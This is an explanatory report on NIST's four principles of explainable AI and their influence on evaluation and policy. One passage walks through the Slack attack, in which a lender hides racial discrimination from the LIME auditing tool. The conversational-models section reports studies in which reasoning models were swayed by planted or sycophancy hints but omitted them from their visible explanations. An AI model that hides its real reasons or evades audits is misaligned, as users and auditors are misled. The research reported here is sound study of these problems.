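A better test of explanation accuracy is to remove the factor the explanation names and see whether the output changes. Suppose a more complicated lending model scores the applicant 0.35, below the 0.5 needed for approval, and the explanation attributes this to her debts. The tester replaces her debts with a typical applicant's, and the score rises to 0.62. Replacing only her years at the same address raises it from 0.35 to just 0.36. The explanation passes, but it would have failed if replacing her debts had barely changed the score.

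Samek and colleagues did this with images, gradually deleting the pixels that an explanation marked as most important and measuring how much the classification score changed. But images with missing pixels are unlike the training data, so the score may fall for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels and retrained the system before measuring its accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues instead checked whether the explanation changed when the model did. If an explanation highlights the same pixels for two differently trained models, it probably reflects the image more than the model.

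A dishonest developer can exploit tests that rely on altered inputs. The explanation tool LIME takes one decision, creates many slight variations of the input and records the system's output for each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs and presents that model's weights as the reasons. Slack and colleagues, whose attack Phillips and colleagues described, showed how to deceive it. A lender that wanted to hide racial discrimination could proceed like this:

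1. It builds a filter that distinguishes real applications from the artificial ones that LIME creates.
2. It sends real applications to a model that discriminates by race.
3. It sends the artificial ones to a harmless model that looks only at income and debt.

LIME then explains the harmless model, while the other one makes the decisions about real applicants. A deletion test could fail in the same way, because its inputs are artificial too. An auditor would do better to compare the decisions real applicants received. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also thought large-scale statistics were probably better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

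There was no established test for knowledge limits in 2021. Phillips and his co-authors knew of only limited work on the subject and left it out of their review.

### How well do people meet the principles?

Phillips and colleagues also applied the four principles to people, considering only how they explain their own decisions. People readily give reasons, but having to put a judgment into words can make the judgment worse. People also often fail to make their explanations understood. Research on juries, for example, found that most types of explanation from forensic scientists were misleading or easy to misunderstand.

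People do worst on accuracy. In choice-blindness experiments, the experimenter typically lets someone choose between two options, secretly swaps them, and asks for the reasons for the choice. Many people don't notice the swap and explain a choice they never made. People are also inaccurate about which facial features they use to identify someone, which is a problem for anyone who has to justify a face match in court. Phillips and his co-authors also cited brain activity that precedes awareness of a decision by up to ten seconds. This evidence is weaker, because a decision could form early for the same reason the person later gives.

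People do somewhat better on knowledge limits. They misjudge how they rank against others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is right.

Phillips and his co-authors concluded that people have only a limited ability to meet the principles, so replacing a machine with a person doesn't guarantee a truthful explanation. Still, matching people may not be enough for machines, since one lending system can repeat the same hidden mistake thousands of times. The co-authors left open how much better machines should be. They hoped that people and machines together might explain decisions better than either alone, as they can be more accurate together. The evidence for this is thin. In the 2018 face study, the gain in accuracy came from averaging ratings, and neither the people nor the machines had to explain theirs.

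### Interpretable models or counterfactuals?

Rudin had earlier argued that explanations attached to opaque models must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, a user can't tell which 10% of the explanations to disbelieve. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

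Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with only three rules had similar error rates. It predicted arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Rudin suggested banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

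That case is strong for lending and bail, where the data are mostly meaningful quantities like debts and prior arrests, but weaker for face recognition. Rudin acknowledged that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thought some forms of it were possible without losing accuracy. Phillips and his co-authors described the dispute over whether interpretability reduces accuracy but did not take a side. Their principles are still compatible with her proposal, because a model that is its own explanation automatically satisfies the third principle.

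Wachter and colleagues argued almost the reverse, that an explanation can be useful without revealing how the system works internally. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the outcome. For example, it might tell a loan applicant who earns £30,000 that they would have got the loan if they earned £45,000.

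To find one, they search for a new input *x′* that minimizes

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the original input, *f* is the model and *y′* is the desired output. The first term penalizes outputs that differ from *y′*, and the second penalizes moving far from *x*. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to *y′*. Distance is the sum of the changes in each variable, each divided by that variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies.

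The invented applicant could get her loan by cutting her payments by $150 a month or earning $375 more. If the typical variation is $300 for payments and $1,000 for income, the distances are 0.5 and 0.375, so the method selects the raise, though she may find it much easier to refinance her debts. Wachter and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested offering several different counterfactuals.

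Wachter and colleagues also warned against reading too much into what a counterfactual omits. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For Black students, the counterfactuals changed the student's race, which showed that the model depended on it. For white students, the same model's counterfactuals left race unchanged. In images, changes too small for a person to see can flip the output, so they wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals there. That caution applies to face recognition.

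The final NIST text appears to reverse the position of Wachter's team. Phillips and colleagues wrote that the team argue explanations "do need to meet the explanation accuracy property". The word "not" is almost certainly missing, because the next sentence says the team consider counterfactuals sufficient, and the team's own paper argues that explanations need not reveal a system's internal logic.

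Even with the "not" restored, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A correctly computed counterfactual is a true statement about the system, so, like the tornado warning, it is accurate even if it is incomplete. Rudin thought counterfactuals were generally insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because they give no guidance on how to weigh facts missing from the database, such as a job the applicant starts next week.

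### Conversational models

In 2021 Phillips and his co-authors knew of no system capable of two-way explanation, but conversational AI models now offer it routinely. A person can ask why, say that the answer made no sense, and get a simpler answer or a question in return. This makes it much easier to fit an explanation to its audience, but a fluent explanation can still be false.

Later researchers have tested this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favors answer B. If the hint sways the model, an accurate explanation should mention it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), an AI judge classed 69.7% of reasoning models' explanations as faithful by this standard, while a second automated method classed 82.6% as faithful. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on sycophancy hints, which invite the model to agree with someone. The result therefore depends heavily on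 the grading method, even when the true reason is planted in advance. Keyword counts also suggested that models often mentioned a hint in their internal reasoning but left it out of the visible answer, which is what most people read.

Earlier results were worse. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study that found rates as low as 25% for some types of hint, though in models that are now well out of date. All these tests cover only reasons that the researchers planted. When a model refuses a real loan, nobody has a known true reason to check its explanation against.

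Knowledge limits now have a test too, at least for factual questions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) calculates a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model gets wrong or declines. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its rate is 50%. The rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

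Accuracy alone isn't enough to measure the fourth principle either. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the firm's test of factual knowledge. That ranking doesn't measure how often the model guesses when it should decline.

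## What influence have the principles and his testing methods had?

Phillips asked for criticism of the four principles when NIST released them as a draft in August 2020. He said that an explanation good enough for an engineer might not work for someone with a different background, so he wanted people with other perspectives to help refine the draft. In NIST's announcement, he described the goal as trying "to flesh out the field so that discussions can be fruitful."

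The press coverage is better evidence that the principles were publicized than that they had influence. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* and Smith (2020), in the trade publication MeriTalk, relied on the announcement and its quotations from Phillips, and neither included an outside opinion. Outside opinions came in the formal comments that NIST's *Call for Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) invited from August 17 to October 15. NIST lists 54 respondents, including Google, IBM, Bank of America and Cynthia Rudin.

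### What the comments changed

NIST posted the comments without replies. Where the final text matches a comment, the match may be due to that comment, another one, or the team's own second thoughts. Phillips and his co-authors said only that the comments and a public workshop had informed the principles as a whole.

In *MITRE Response to NIST Call for Comments*, Hadjimichael (2020) commented on the draft for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for US agencies. The draft required explanations that "individual users" could understand, and he asked whether that meant every user or only the intended ones. The final principle refers to "intended consumer(s)", although the abstract still has "individual users". He also pointed out that the draft's sentence about Wachter and colleagues was missing a "not". The final version repeats the error, so the team evidently did not act on every comment,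 even uncontroversial ones.

Hadjimichael objected mainly to the knowledge limits principle. A classifier trained only on bird species has no category for "not a bird", so it has to name a bird even when shown an apple. Another classifier might give every species a low probability, but then the user can already see that it is unsure. Hadjimichael concluded that the principle was impossible to follow in the first case and added nothing in the second. He also doubted that it was really a property of explanations.

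The point about low probabilities is weaker than it looks, because a user still has to know how low a score is too low. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles and sent NIST a replacement passage listing relevant research. The passage offered an answer to the apple example by naming out-of-distribution detection, the study of how to recognize inputs unlike the training data. Phillips and his co-authors kept the principle but did not use the passage.

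The institute had more success with the definition of an output. The draft defined an output as the result of a query, which fits a loan decision but not a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. The institute suggested adding the actions of AI agents, such as self-driving cars. The final definition covers actions, and its examples include automated driving.

Several commenters disliked the comparison of AI with people. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a digital rights group, argued that AI should meet a significantly higher standard because designers can control an AI system more than people can control their own minds. The Future of Life Institute worried that readers would treat human performance as good enough. Phillips and his co-authors kept the comparison as a baseline.

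The Center for Data Innovation (2020), a technology policy think tank, challenged the assumption that explanations build trust. It cited an experiment by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues in which 327 people used systems for detecting offensive tweets. People trusted the more accurate systems more, but adding any explanation to a highly accurate one, whether true or false, reduced their trust. This is a good reason not to promise developers that explanations will increase users' trust, but a weaker reason to leave explanations out, since users should trust a system only as much as it deserves. The think tank also wanted NIST to remove a reference to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, arguing that the act does not require credit agencies to explain their decisions, but the final text still cites it.

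### The January 2021 workshop

NIST held an online workshop on the draft from January 26 to 28, 2021. Five of the nine panelists had sent comments, three more came from companies that had, and the ninth worked for NIST. According to NIST's summary, which Phillips wrote with Hahn, Fontana, Yates and Matthew Smith, 563 people attended. NIST dates the summary to August 2022. It records what outsiders said and does not give NIST's own position.

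Panelists agreed that people need explanations at every stage of an AI system's life, but that what they need depends on who is explaining what to whom. Participants in the smaller sessions wanted a common vocabulary and accepted standards for measuring explanations. They also warned that explanations carry risks to privacy and security. Some panelists wanted to manage those risks by adapting existing frameworks, while others preferred methods made specifically for AI.

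The final text has a section on risk that the draft lacked. One risk it describes is that someone who collects enough explanations of a system might piece together its owner's trade secrets. The workshop probably influenced this section, since NIST had said it expected to use the workshop feedback in the revision and one of the three panels was about risk. But Microsoft (2020) had also asked for a risk-based approach in its written comment, and no published record shows how much each contributed.

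### Into the AI Risk Management Framework

Hadjimichael had also asked NIST to distinguish explainability from interpretability. One of Phillips's co-authors, Broniatowski (2021), did so in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a separate report published five months before the final version of "Four Principles". He argued that an explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, whereas an interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, for example, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

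He based the distinction on psychological research which found that people store a detailed record of what they saw and, at the same time, a simple "gist" of what it means. A beachgoer who sees a forecast with a 6.1342% chance of rain may remember only "essentially no chance of rain" and go to the beach, while a meteorologist who can inspect the model might notice signs of a cold front and stay home. A more detailed explanation therefore helps only people with the expertise to use it.

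NIST included this distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The law firm Wiley had predicted in *Can AI Explain Itself?* that NIST would develop a risk-based framework that included explainability. In October 2021 NIST published a draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, to discuss eight proposed characteristics of trustworthy AI. The finished framework has seven, including "explainable and interpretable", according to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

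According to JD Supra's *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*, the framework considers a system explainable if someone can explain the mechanisms underlying its operation, and interpretable if someone can explain its outputs in relation to the purpose for which it was created. These are Broniatowski's definitions in different words. The framework also refers readers to both his report and "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence", so the influence is documented, but it did not keep Phillips's four-part structure.

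| Principle | What became of it in the framework |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Part of "explainable", which now means explaining how the system works |
| Meaningful | Overlaps with "interpretable", which is about what an output means for its purpose |
| Explanation accuracy | Not a separate characteristic |
| Knowledge limits | Not a separate characteristic, but organizations should document a system's knowledge limits |

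The change to knowledge limits is substantial. Phillips and his co-authors wanted the system itself to decline when a case is beyond its limits. With documentation, the operator can read what the limits are but is responsible for respecting them. This is close to what the Center for Data Innovation had wanted. It argued that developers can't foresee every harmful use and that only the operator can check whether a system is working under the right conditions.

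The loss of explanation accuracy as a separate principle may be partly just a change in name, since Broniatowski's definition already requires an accurate description of the mechanism. But an auditor can more easily forget to ask whether an explanation everyone understands is also true when accuracy is part of a combined characteristic rather than its own principle.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and plans to update the accompanying Playbook afterward. The Playbook suggests ways to carry out the framework's recommendations.

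### Law and later research

In law, resemblance to the principles is especially poor evidence of their influence, because some similar legal requirements are older. Broniatowski quotes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires American lenders to disclose their main reasons for refusing credit and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which covers much of the first and third principles. Phillips and his co-authors said that laws like this were part of the motivation for explainable AI.

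The principles influenced later research by Broniatowski, one of their co-authors. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (2025), Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues cited the framework and said that people often conflate explainability and interpretability. They set out to measure each with psychometric methods, which psychologists use to measure attitudes and abilities. This continues the work on measurement that "Four Principles" called for, but because Broniatowski led it, it is not evidence that outsiders took up the idea.

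### A roadmap without a destination?

Hadjimichael asked what guarantees, if any, the principles were meant to provide. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted NIST to apply them to the government's own AI systems, or at least to describe how it expected people to use them. The final version has no pass mark or compliance test, so a company can claim to follow the principles with little risk of anyone proving it wrong.

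Phillips and colleagues described the principles as a "roadmap for future measurement and evaluation activities" and expected them to need refinement. They said that measures of explanation accuracy might not be universal. Microsoft had gone further and called universal metrics impractical because audiences and situations vary so much. This is a fair reason not to set a single pass mark, but it doesn't rule out tests for particular uses. A regulator could, for example, set a standard for loan refusals without having one for medical diagnoses.

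NIST's *AI Research* (2020), the web page for the explainability project, describes a planned "metrologist's guide to AI systems", a guide for measurement specialists. NIST last updated the page in March 2026. It still describes the guide as planned and carries a notice that the page is no longer maintained.

Conversational AI has made the breadth of the principles more of a problem. The knowledge limits principle applies to systems designed for certain conditions, and it is easy to check whether a bird classifier is being used within them. A general-purpose model has to handle almost any question, so hardly anything is clearly outside its domain, and the principle only requires that the model be confident enough to answer.

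### The testing methods within biometrics

The influence of Phillips's tests is easiest to document in face recognition. NIST traces the design of the 2000 vendor test to FERET and his writing. He directed the 2002 and 2006 tests himself, so their similarity to FERET shows continuity in his own work rather than adoption by others.

His awards are better evidence that others adopted his methods, although they do not specify what was adopted. According to NIST, the IEEE Computer Society awarded him the first Mark Everingham Prize in 2013 for his work on competitions and its "influences and adoption by computer vision and biometrics". The prize carries more weight than praise from NIST, his employer, because it came from a professional society, but this account of the reasons for it is NIST's. NIST gave him a career award in 2022, crediting his research with directing the field toward uncovering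 limitations and establishing best practices for measurement. NIST also quotes *Discover* magazine, which called him "the most influential scientist in facial recognition" in 2015.

These judgments concern his standing in biometrics and computer vision. They don't show that the people who now test chatbots learned their methods from him.

### Do today's AI evaluations descend from his?

Four features of Phillips's tests are now familiar in AI evaluation: a shared challenge problem, test data withheld from developers, an independent tester, and a comparison with people. But he didn't introduce this kind of measurement to NIST. In a draft on AI measurement and evaluation, NIST dates its work in the area to tests of automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, about 25 years before FERET. A newer NIST program may therefore resemble FERET simply because both come from an agency with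 a longer history of testing.

For example, ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, resembles Phillips's tests, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they influenced it. *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes how teams submit an application and NIST runs the evaluation, much as vendors sent their programs to NIST in 2006. But those programs ran offline, while the ARIA slides show NIST exchanging queries and answers with the team's model over the internet. If the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer could in principle see the questions as they arrive, making them harder to keep secret for a second test. ARIA's field testing also evaluates what happens when human testers interact with an application, whereas Phillips had people do the same task as the machine.

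Two other documents point to different precedents for independent testing. NIST's *Measure*, a part of the Playbook, recommends independent assessors and separate testing teams. Its references for that recommendation include Federal Reserve guidance on managing the risks of financial models and an engineering standard on independent verification, but nothing by Phillips. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that works on technology policy, also favors independent evaluations with replicable methods. It draws a comparison with finance, where it says companies rely on one another's audited statements.

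A planned international standard is unlikely to spread his methods much further. NIST has outlined a draft on testing and evaluating AI that it hopes an international committee will take up, but it expects to leave out specific recommendations on methods. A standard that general could encourage testing without requiring anyone to withhold data or recruit a human comparison group.

Phillips himself extended the comparison with people to AI explanations. When NIST announced the draft of "Four Principles", it connected the new work with his earlier research on combining people with AI. But "Four Principles" used only part of his earlier method. It relied on existing psychological research instead of giving people and machines the same test, which the face studies had done.
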